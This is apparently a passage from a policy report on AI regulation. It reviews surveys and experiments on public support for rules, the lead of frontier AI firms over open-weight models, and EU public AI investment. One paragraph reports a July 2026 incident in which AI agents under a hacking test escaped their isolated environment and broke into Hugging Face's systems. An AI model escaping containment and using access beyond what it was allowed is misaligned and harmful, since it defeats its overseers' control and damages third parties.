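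A difference of one standard deviation on this measure was associated with 0.23 standard deviations more support for slowing AI (about a third of a point on the seven-point scale) and 0.20 more support for bans. These figures are adjusted for demographics and trust in AI companies and AI technology. They fell to 0.16 and 0.12 after further adjustment for how risky respondents thought AI was. Perceived risk had a much stronger association with support, at 0.49 for slowing AI and 0.59 for bans.

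Without those adjustments the association almost disappears. The simple correlation between the government measure and support for slowing AI is about −0.05. This is because people who trust governments also tend to trust AI companies and AI technology, and trust in either goes with less support for slowing development. Ignoring the small influence of demographics, the reported figures fit together like this:

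0.23 − (0.27 × 0.50) − (0.37 × 0.39) ≈ −0.05

The adjusted association between the government measure and support is 0.23. The adjusted association with support is −0.27 for trust in companies and −0.37 for trust in AI technology, and these two kinds of trust correlate with the government measure at 0.50 and 0.39, respectively. The government measure's positive direct association with support and its negative indirect associations through the two kinds of trust nearly cancel out.

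The simple correlation is the relevant figure for a politician who wants to know whether trusting voters are more likely to support a slowdown, and it suggests that they aren't. The adjusted figure is closer to how much a person's support would change if they became more convinced of the government's power while their view of AI companies stayed the same, but only if that belief affects support at all.

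Cremaschi and colleagues found that views of EU regulation were the best predictor of whether German respondents wanted legal requirements for AI, explaining 32.9 percent of the variation. They call this measure "perceived policy adequacy", but it records whether respondents thought the EU's rules were too strict, appropriate or not strict enough, not whether they believed the rules would work. Support for legal requirements was 93 percent among those who said "not strict enough", 92 percent among those who said "appropriate" and, unsurprisingly, lower among those who said "too strict", at 73 percent.

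In June 2023, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, only 23 percent of respondents had heard of it, but 92 percent gave an opinion on its strictness. Many were probably expressing a general attitude to regulation.

The largest of the three studies found no clear link between trust in government and support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" on a seven-point scale. After adjustment for other characteristics, people with high trust in their government scored 0.12 points higher than those with low trust (95 percent confidence interval about −0.03 to 0.28), so the true difference may be zero or modestly positive. People who saw AI as a high risk scored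 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as a low one.

In a separate, exploratory analysis, Lundgren and Tallberg did find a link between trust and who people want to make the rules. People with high trust in their government more strongly preferred government authorities to technology companies. People with low trust may be just as sure that AI needs rules but less sure that the state should write them.

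### Why the results differ

The three studies use similar language for different beliefs.

| Study | What it asked about government or rules | What counted as support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullock and colleagues | Trust in governments and their power to regulate AI | Slowing AI development or banning advanced AI | Positive association, but only after adjustment |
| Cremaschi and colleagues | Whether EU rules are too strict, appropriate or not strict enough | Legal requirements for AI | Lower support among those who say "too strict" |
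| Lundgren and Tallberg | General confidence in the national government | Agreement that AI requires regulation | No clear association |

The American and seven-country results are compatible if belief in the government's power matters more than general trust. A voter may dislike the current president and distrust ministers but still believe an agency with inspectors could stop a company from training a dangerous model. That voter would score low on the seven-country trust question and fairly high on two of the three AIMS questions. The AIMS data offer some support for this explanation, because the trust question on its own correlates negatively with support for slowing AI (about −0.28), whereas the combined measure has almost no correlation with it.

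The studies also measure different outcomes. Respondents can agree that AI "requires regulation" without committing to much or expecting any government to act. Enforcement matters more to someone considering a ban, because a ban could cost a great deal and achieve nothing if developers ignored it. The studies also cover different countries and years, so nobody can tell from these results alone which difference matters most.

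Even a strong association between believing that government can regulate AI and supporting regulation would not show which causes the other. The belief might lead people to support regulation. But people who already want a slowdown might persuade themselves that it is achievable, and people who dislike regulation might say that it can't work, since that is easier to defend than opposing safety. Hirschman described opponents of reform arguing in a similar way. Something else could also produce both the belief and the support. For example, someone who grew up under an effective public administration may both expect rules to work and want more of them.

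The German model by Cremaschi and colleagues is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which answers help to predict which others. An algorithm chose the links, but the researchers ruled out some directions beforehand, such as arrows from people's views of AI or its regulation to their political orientation. Because the answers come from a single survey, an arrow from views of EU rules to support for legal requirements shows that one helps to predict the other, but not that changing the first would change the second.

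Researchers could learn more by surveying the same people repeatedly and checking whether a change in one belief came before a change in the other. An experiment would provide stronger evidence, because the researchers would change one belief themselves.

### Experiments on which rules people prefer

Lundgren and Tallberg ran such an experiment alongside their survey, though they varied the proposed rules and did not try to change people's beliefs about whether rules work. Each respondent saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in warfare, and chose one from each pair. The researchers randomly varied whether a proposal aimed to protect people's safety or strengthen innovation, whether government authorities or technology companies would develop it, and whether it would apply nationally or internationally. Because these features were randomized, the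 researchers can attribute differences in people's choices to them.

Safety had the largest effect. Respondents were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a safety proposal than an innovation proposal, while government authorship and international scope each added only about 3 points. The preference for safety was stronger among respondents who thought AI's consequences were unpredictable.

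Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred rules from government, Brazilians slightly preferred rules from companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people look to companies where states are less well equipped to govern complex technology. If so, doubts about a government's ability affect who people want to make the rules more than whether they want rules. With only seven countries, though, many other national differences could explain the pattern.

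Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, Americans had no clear preference, and people in the other five countries preferred international rules. This is discouraging for supporters of a treaty, because the participation of the United States and China matters most. However, people can prefer national rules without believing that a treaty would fail, and the experiment did not measure that belief.

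Policymakers may resemble respondents with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job more than they resemble the public as a whole. Lundgren and Tallberg found that this group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points smaller than that of people with none of these characteristics, and its preference for government over companies was 8.6 points larger. Most of this group were presumably not officials, but the difference is a reason for caution in assuming that ministers share the public's priorities.

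A second experiment, reported in Abendroth-Dias's *Who, why, and when to regulate AI?*, included policymakers. The study drew on 1,375 people in the EU and the United States, including officials, their advisers, regulators, lobbyists, academics and members of the public. Interviews with 65 AI experts and government officials helped to shape the experiment. The other 1,310 participants each read about a randomly assigned type of risk, such as disinformation, job losses or dangers to children online.

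Abendroth-Dias found that reading about disinformation or child safety influenced conservatives' attitudes to regulation more than liberals'. Liberals expressed more support for regulation overall, so their support may have had less room to increase. The abstract gives no effect sizes, and it doesn't separate policymakers from the public, so it doesn't show how officials in particular respond. Abendroth-Dias also found that Americans were more satisfied than Europeans with their government's record on technology regulation. The EU has regulated technology more heavily, so satisfaction evidently doesn't depend only on how much a government regulates.

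### Experiments on optimism and pessimism

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested how political messages about AI change what people want from politicians. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. About 3,300 read no message. Each of the others read one of three statements by a fictional politician and had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing.

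The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement described both possibilities and promised both kinds of policy. Participants then said whether they thought politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

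Among people who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition. The statements changed these shares as follows, in percentage points:

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No statistically significant change |

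The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want intervention but not more willing to sign a petition. The balanced statement moved support for intervention and willingness to sign in opposite directions. A statement can therefore change what people want from government without changing what they will do about it. Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political issue reduces mobilisation, but their results support this only for the optimistic and balanced statements.

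Almost 43 percent of the whole sample said they would sign the petition, but only about 3 percent did so on the website. Part of the difference could be because people thought petitions were pointless, were reluctant to sign in public, or found signing inconvenient, since the link appeared only at the end of the survey. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment does not show whether any statement affected whether people signed.

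The effects on policy views did not seem to last. Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 participants about two months later and found no differences between the groups in demand for intervention. The smaller sample could easily have missed a difference of two or three points, but would probably have detected one as large as the original 6.7. A single message may therefore have little effect on a debate that lasts for years, but officials and voters hear claims about AI repeatedly.

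These three statements differed in how optimistic they were about jobs and the economy, but all ended with a promise of policies, which implied that government action could still work. The pessimistic statement therefore combined a warning with a remedy, the combination that should work best according to protection motivation theory. No participant read the warning without the remedy, so the experiment can't show whether a warning alone would have made people give up.

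Battiston and colleagues also asked participants for arguments for or against intervention and used an AI model to sort the answers into eight categories, one of which was mistrust of politicians. They merged the eight categories into four for their main analysis. Counting the mistrust category separately could show how many people oppose intervention because they expect politicians to handle it badly.

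### An experiment on futility and lateness

None of these three experiments tells some participants that a measure is futile or too late and compares them with people who hear that it can still work. Such a test would be fairly simple to run. Every participant could read the same description of AI risk and of a bill like Marta's, which would require outside testing of new models before release. The researchers would then divide participants at random into four groups:

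- People in the first group would read nothing more.
- The second group would read an argument that testing would have worked a few years ago but that too many capable models are now in circulation.
- An argument for the third group would hold that testing could never work, because developers can always train a model to pass.
- The fourth group would read evidence that outside testers have found dangerous faults in models and that developers have fixed them.

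Participants would then rate the bill's likely effect, enforcement and timing so that the researchers could check whether each text had changed only the intended belief. An argument that the bill comes too late might also lower trust in the regulator, and without these ratings the researchers would not know which change had affected support.

Survey experiments should also ask about other measures, such as stronger cyber defences or public spending on safety research, because someone who reads that it is too late for testing might turn to one of these with more urgency. If support for the bill fell but support for the alternatives rose, the too-late argument would have redirected people's efforts. If support for everything fell, it would have discouraged them altogether, a difference that would be missed by asking only about the bill.

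A survey experiment would be more realistic if its wording came from real debates. For example, one group could read William Dally's remark about the genie and another Senator Blumenthal's about the horse and the barn. Researchers could then compare the groups' support for licensing AI developers. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the speaker, researchers would have to leave out the speakers' names or vary them separately.

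The public version would need a large sample. Suppose that 64 percent of people support the bill and the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point change, using the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The number they need in each group is roughly:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,450

An experiment with four groups would require about 5,800 people, roughly half as many as Battiston and colleagues surveyed. Officials are harder to recruit. If about 500 took part, as in each year of the survey of local US officials, each group would have only 125 people. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 17 points or more, so it could miss an effect large enough to decide a close vote.

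Researchers could learn more from a small group of officials by adapting the paired proposals that Lundgren and Tallberg used, because each official would make many choices. The measures in each pair would differ in their expected effect if developers complied, their chance of being enforced and how soon they would have to start. Researchers could then see how much effectiveness officials would give up for a better chance of enforcement, which none of the polls or experiments described here can show.

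## How far a few firms lead

How far ahead the leading AI companies are partly determines whether public money could produce a rival and whether regulators could stand up to them. Experts disagree about whether the lead will last, and CFR's respondents split 46 to 54 on the question. The size of the present lead also depends on whether one measures model capability, compute, capital or expertise, and different companies lead in each.

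### Capability, compute, capital and expertise

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led narrowly in September 2026, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra was ahead in mathematics and Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average.

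A partly different group of companies owns the compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, though the estimate misses some chips. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among them because, according to Epoch AI, they rent nearly all the compute they use, mostly from these five. A researcher at Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had less than a quarter of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. A developer can therefore reach the frontier without owning data centres, but it needs a great deal of money and suppliers willing to rent to it.

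The gap is easiest to see in capital. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to make $720 billion to $740 billion in capital expenditures in 2026. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The June edition of *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) projects that spending by the largest data centre companies will pass $1 trillion in 2027. These totals cover far more than training new models, including the data centres that serve customers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the cost of producing a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Many governments could afford that once, but far fewer could afford it every year while also building the data centres.

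Expertise has no comparable index. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) reports that Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, said at a September 2026 panel that capital, compute and talent are in two countries, the United States and China. He also put Europe's share of global open-source model use at about 2 percent. That figure reflects which models people choose, so it is weak evidence of how many skilled researchers Europe has.

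### A loop that could preserve the lead

The case for lasting dominance is that a company that is ahead today will use its lead to stay ahead. On this view, more compute produces better models, better models attract customers, and the customers' money buys more compute.

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus that the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, gives the best public account of this cycle. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times the figure for a year earlier, while its spending on compute and infrastructure nearly quadrupled to $8.95 billion. That spending fell from 201 percent of revenue to 55 percent, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) points out, so revenue now covers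 it with money left over for other costs.

Anthropic has also committed to much larger purchases. The Indian Express cites a New York Times tally of agreements worth up to $807 billion for compute, chips and data centres over the coming decade, though some are conditional and the final bill could be lower. A shortage of compute could make these agreements more valuable. Researchers at Epoch AI estimate that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply it is growing only three- to fourfold. A newcomer may therefore struggle to rent compute even if it has the money.

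AI systems may add another step to the cycle by helping to design their successors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's business plan centers on this, and that the company would lose to its rivals if it failed at it. If he is right, even a company near the top doesn't consider its position secure.

Growth through this cycle does not by itself guarantee a permanent lead. Suppose one company has 10 units of compute and another has 5. If both double their compute every year, the leader will always have twice as much. If the smaller company grows 2.5-fold a year, perhaps because it can copy methods the leader had to discover, it will catch up in about three years. The leader increases its relative lead only if being ahead makes it grow faster than its rival, for example because customers will pay only for the best model.

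The cycle also depends on investors. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google, Meta and Amazon each spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares, and Meta is considering $95 billion. Along with Microsoft, they lost about $900 billion in market value after announcing their results, even though Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled. If investors stopped providing money, the companies would have to limit their spending to what they earn from customers. That would weaken the leaders, but it might hurt smaller developers more because they have less revenue.

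### How closely open-weight models follow

Open-weight models are the main evidence against a lasting lead. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, is an example of such a lag. It scored 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model that Google had released five months earlier. The margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159, so the lag for any single model is only approximate.

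*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a similar gap in hacking ability. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a corporate network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

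| Measure | When | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General capability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking ability (AISI) | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking ability (AISI) | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking ability (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The last figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and it doesn't show that the gap has widened since AISI's study, because the two organisations use different tests. Together, the estimates suggest that open-weight developers are keeping up but not closing the gap. AISI also warned that its result does not predict whether they will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. UK AISI and CAISI, a US government centre, made a first check in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary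 Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and found that Moonshot's next model performed significantly below the newest closed ones.

A short lag in months can also mean a large gap in quality. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) scores every model on version 4.1 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a rival to Epoch AI's index. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model then available scored 60. Comparing a model from the French developer Mistral with these two requires its version 4.1 score, because a score from another version could make Europe look further behind, or closer, than it is.

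### Catching up with less compute

Open-weight developers do not stay close by matching the leaders' compute. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If a leader's compute grew at that rate, a rival exactly four months behind would have about 74 percent as much:

2.5^(−1/3) ≈ 0.74

In practice, followers seem to use much less compute than leaders. In the table that Epoch AI publishes with its index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 after a training run of about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150.0 after an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵. Kimi K2.5 therefore used about 9 percent as much compute, although Epoch AI calls its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

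Followers may have found better methods, or they may benefit from the leaders' work by reading published research or training a model on a stronger model's answers (distillation). Which explanation is correct affects how long the leaders' dominance will last, because a developer with better methods could eventually overtake them, whereas one that relies on copying them can stay close behind but will find it hard to pass.

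Prices for a given level of capability are falling too. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on tasks that both always solved. In one pair, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures are based on advertised prices, which a company can set below its costs to win customers. Leading companies have also cut prices. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model costs 20 percent less to use than Fable 5.1 and beats it on the company's own tests.

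Because imitation is cheap, a company has only a few months to charge for an ability that nobody else offers. This weakens the link between better models and revenue, but the leaders have kept growing so far. Anthropic's revenue rose fourteenfold while open-weight models were only months behind. Evidently, many customers pay a high price for the newest model or for a supplier they trust.

### Why a change of leader is not a new entrant

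GPT-4 held the top place on Epoch AI's index for about a year from March 2023. Since February 2024 the lead has passed between models 17 times, and the median model has kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The lead would not change so often if a single company were dominant.

But the lead can pass back and forth among a few companies without a newcomer ever taking it. Globaia, which uses Epoch AI's data, counts 12 changes from one laboratory to another since GPT-4, which suggests that in at least five of the 17 changes in the lead, a company overtook its own earlier model. ProPakistani reports that Anthropic regained the lead in 2026 with Claude Fable 5, having last held it in 2024. The rivalry forces these companies to improve their models and cut prices, but it isn't evidence that a newcomer, such as a country hoping to build its own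 frontier model, would succeed.

A new company was able to join the top group, at least with exceptional access to money. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and two years later its Grok 4 scored about the same as OpenAI's o3 in Epoch AI's table. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for training Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher. This suggests that large amounts of compute can bring a company near the frontier but don't guarantee first place. Staying there has since become more expensive. SpaceX, which bought xAI, plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which draws on the Financial Times.

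### Two readings of DeepSeek's R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem step by step before answering. Many people took it as proof that efficiency can replace compute. An analysis at the time, listed in Epoch AI's catalogue, concluded that R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Later estimates partly support this view. In Epoch AI's table, the May 2025 version of R1 matches Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, and took about an eighth of the compute to train.

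The same event can be read as evidence that DeepSeek needed substantial capacity before it could be efficient. DeepSeek's reported cost of less than $6 million covers only the final training run of the base model, not earlier experiments, failed attempts, salaries or the purchase of chips. DeepSeek already had the base model, the staff who built it and enough compute to train it. It also knew that the approach could work, because OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four months earlier. Ball and Ramakrishnan count DeepSeek among the companies that replicated o1's approach.

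R1's performance was also less impressive than the first reactions suggested. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of results on a test called WeirdML, describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model, but finds that it did not fully catch up with closed models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but they think newer open-weight models, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

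Both readings are partly right. R1 is good evidence that an experienced team can match a recent model with much less compute, but poor evidence that an inexperienced team could. Larger companies can also adopt the same efficient methods and apply them to their larger supply of compute. A minister who accepts only the first reading may think that the 100 billion euros one European expert wanted for a joint laboratory is far too much. One who accepts only the second may think that any smaller sum would be wasted. R1 supports neither conclusion, because DeepSeek spent less than the leaders but did not start from nothing.

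### How dominance can weaken regulation

Even if followers remain only months behind, the leading companies can greatly influence regulation, because governments depend on them for expertise and for access to models and records that only the companies hold. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a "dearth of technical expertise" in government, and several of IST's respondents made the same complaint.

The investigation of an incident in July 2026 shows how far this dependence can go. During a test of hacking ability at OpenAI, AI agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, produced a 91-page report on the incident. According to Broadband Breakfast, Frazier said that they worked unpaid, lacked some of the relevant files and relied on $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI.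 He added that it was still unclear how deep the breach had gone into OpenAI's systems. The outsiders could investigate only as much as the company allowed, although this does not show that OpenAI influenced their findings.

This dependence can lead officials to defer to developers. An official who cannot test a model may accept the developer's view of how dangerous it is, and then its view of which rules are practical. This can happen without threats or deception, because the official has no other source. In Marta's calculation, the developer would supply the figures for both the size of the loss and the share of it that her bill could prevent. One remedy is to give governments their own expertise. Johannes Bauer, an economist on the same panel as Frazier, proposed a body like the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress until Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

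Governments may also hesitate because they fear losing investment. When four companies plan to spend more than $700 billion in a year, a region that hopes for a data centre has a reason not to offend them. The size of the sums makes this fear plausible, but it does not show that officials act on it. A company's threat to leave is also less credible if the company wants to keep its customers there. Lee Tiedrich, a former US government adviser, told the panel that complying with European rules is "not really negotiable" for a company doing business there. According to Broadband Breakfast, Anthropic adopted the EU's standard for marking AI-generated content for all its users, including those outside Europe. A government with a large market can therefore have considerable influence over companies based elsewhere, more than a small country whose main attraction is cheap electricity.

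### Whether a few large firms are easier to oversee

Concentration can also help a regulator. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten companies in the United States that produce frontier systems. They argue that a law should apply to these companies as a whole, as financial regulation often does, rather than to particular models. The law might cover any company that spends more than a certain sum on AI research each year. Inspectors could then look at how a company protects its secrets, guards against sabotage and tests unreleased systems.

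Estimates of training compute support their argument. Epoch AI estimates that R1 and Kimi K2.5 were each trained with less than a tenth of California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its speculative estimate for GPT-5 is also below the threshold. A threshold based on a company's spending would still cover OpenAI, regardless of which model it released next. But it might miss a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply, and it would be hard to enforce against a foreign developer with no business in the country.

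Large companies that keep their models closed can also monitor and ban users after release. AISI notes that the developer of an open-weight model permanently loses these options. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, told the panel that "no one knows how to deal with distributed open weight models". The Batch's *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender* describes a two-week period in which the US government and Anthropic each restricted what others could do with frontier models. The power to impose such restrictions can prevent misuse, but it also lets a government or a company cut off people who depend on a model.

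Concentration tends to make compliance seem easier to monitor, because the companies are easy to find, but it also tends to make a demanding law seem harder to pass and enforce, because a growing industry can gain the power to block rules, as in Callander's model.

The benefits of overseeing only the leaders also depend on how far ahead they are. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, safeguards at the leading companies give everyone else about that long to prepare before the same hacking abilities become available without safeguards. AISI describes this gap as time to strengthen defences. For some attacks, that time has already run out. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A law covering only the largest American developers would not stop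 anyone from running GLM-5.3, but delivering security updates faster would give attackers less time to use such attacks.

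## Case studies of public and regional AI investment

The best open-weight models trail the leading models by only a few months, so a government might conclude that it can still catch up, or that it doesn't need to. A government that looks at how much the leading developers spend might conclude that it can no longer catch up. It has at least five options, and each depends on how far ahead it believes the leading developers are and how much time it thinks is left.

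| Choice | Belief it depends on | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Build a frontier laboratory | A newcomer with enough money can still catch up | The leaders' spending outgrows any public budget |
| Build compute for running models | It is too late to lead in models, but not to host the machines that run them | Few customers come, or foreign owners can still cut off the service |
| Specialise in applications or safety | The leaders do not dominate every field | The leaders move into the chosen field |
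| Buy assured access to foreign models | The leaders will stay ahead but will keep a bargain | The supplier or its government breaks the bargain when capacity is scarce |
| Spend little | Waiting costs little, or spending is futile | Access closes before the government changes its mind |

A government may budget little for AI because its ministers think AI is a bubble and see no reason to hurry, or because they think the race is lost and see no reason to enter it. A small budget alone does not show which belief led to it.

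### A European frontier laboratory

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, exists because European governments pooled their money for machines that none of them could easily afford alone. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), written for a think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), proposed doing the same for frontier AI. It estimated that competitive compute would cost 30 to 35 billion euros over three years. The new laboratory's main task would be to make AI trustworthy, which the paper treats as an unsolved scientific problem. The laboratory would have one site for researchers, one to five computing sites, and some private funding.

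Juijn and colleagues blamed Europe's weak position largely on a lack of scale. Eight public European supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips in total, mostly from an older generation, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of 2024. If the leaders were ahead because they had spent more, Europe might catch up by spending enough in one place. But Europe had to act quickly, because the following months could "make or break" the project.

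CFG published a more detailed plan, *Building CERN for AI*, early in 2025, a week after OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $100 billion data centre venture. CFG argued that Stargate was no excuse for "defeatism". It took DeepSeek's recent success as a sign that new methods had given newcomers an opening and that the richest company would not automatically win. CFG wanted an institution that could eventually match the leaders, though it did not promise this from the first day, and that would strengthen Europe's economy and security in the meantime.

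Spread evenly, the money comes to 10 to 12 billion euros a year, or about 2 percent of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend in 2026. Much of the companies' spending pays for serving customers, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. At the prices Ball and Ramakrishnan give for a frontier system, 30 billion euros would probably pay for several, though the laboratory would need more money after the third year.

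### What the European Commission funded instead

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does, but the Commission has mostly paid for computers. Its AI Factories programme provides computing centres for start-ups, companies and researchers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, counts 19 centres, some still under construction, according to Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*. CFG considered the programme valuable but far too small and scattered for frontier development. The programme capped compute investment at 400 million euros per factory, enough for about 5,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, when companies such as OpenAI were building clusters of more than 100,000.

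The EU has also funded models on a much smaller scale. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of about 20 universities, companies and computing centres, started work in February 2025 on open models that cover all the EU's official languages. The EU contributed 20.6 million euros of its initial budget of 37.4 million. The lower estimate for a CERN for AI is about 800 times that initial budget. OpenEuroLLM's budget makes sense if the aim is to give public bodies models that they can inspect and that work well in Estonian or Maltese. It is too small to expect a rival to GPT-6 Astra, so the project provides little evidence of whether a serious attempt at the frontier would fail.

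A plan closer to the CERN idea has struggled. *Europe 2031*, by Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, reports that France, Germany and the Commission announced a Frontier AI Initiative in November 2025. It was supposed to become the world's best-funded non-profit AI research organisation by the end of March 2026, but no such organisation existed by then. Its advisers disagreed about what it should research. Potential funders were also rumoured to be waiting for it to succeed before committing the money it needed to do so, much like the four governments in the computing centre example. This rumour is weak evidence because *Europe 2031* mixes real events with a fictional story. It also gives more ordinary reasons for the shortage of money, including France's debt and Germany's spending on its army.

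### The AI gigafactories

The Commission's largest AI infrastructure plan is for "gigafactories", data centres much bigger than the AI Factories. Von der Leyen announced it in February 2025. On 30 July 2026, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers, invited companies to bid. According to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, the EU and 18 member states will jointly buy computing time from the winners. This gives each site a public customer from the start, which should make private investors more willing to pay for the rest.

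| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| EU funding per site, over two phases | Up to €500 million | Up to €1 billion |
| Original deadline for bids | 12 November 2026 | 12 November 2026 |
| Deadline as of late November 2026 | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

The EU would pay at most 5 billion euros towards its planned AI gigafactories. With national contributions, public funding could reach 10 billion, and the Commission hopes to attract at least 20 billion more from private investors, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* reports that the Commission originally wanted to invest 20 billion itself. So far the EU has committed only about 1 billion, according to Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026). The rest depends on the EU's budget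 for 2028 to 2034, which governments have not yet agreed on.

Even the full 10 billion would be a third of CFG's lower estimate, and the Commission would divide it among as many as seven sites. A Lot 1 gigafactory must start with at least 25,000 advanced processors and later reach 75,000, according to Agence Europe. xAI was already using a cluster of 100,000 in 2024. Newer chips are faster, but the leading developers will have them too. A skilled team like DeepSeek's could still do useful work on such a site, but the gigafactories would not give Europe a computing advantage over any frontier developer.

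Some potential bidders doubt that there will be enough customers. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays another outlet's interviews with participants, who said that very few European companies want to rent compute to train their own models. The call reportedly requires an even split between training models and running them, whereas industry experts put current demand at roughly 30 percent training and 70 percent running. Public money would also cover only the AI chips, leaving companies to pay for buildings, staff and electricity. These bidders would benefit from better terms, but their complaint is consistent with the EU's commitments being smaller than its ambitions.

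### Why the bids are late

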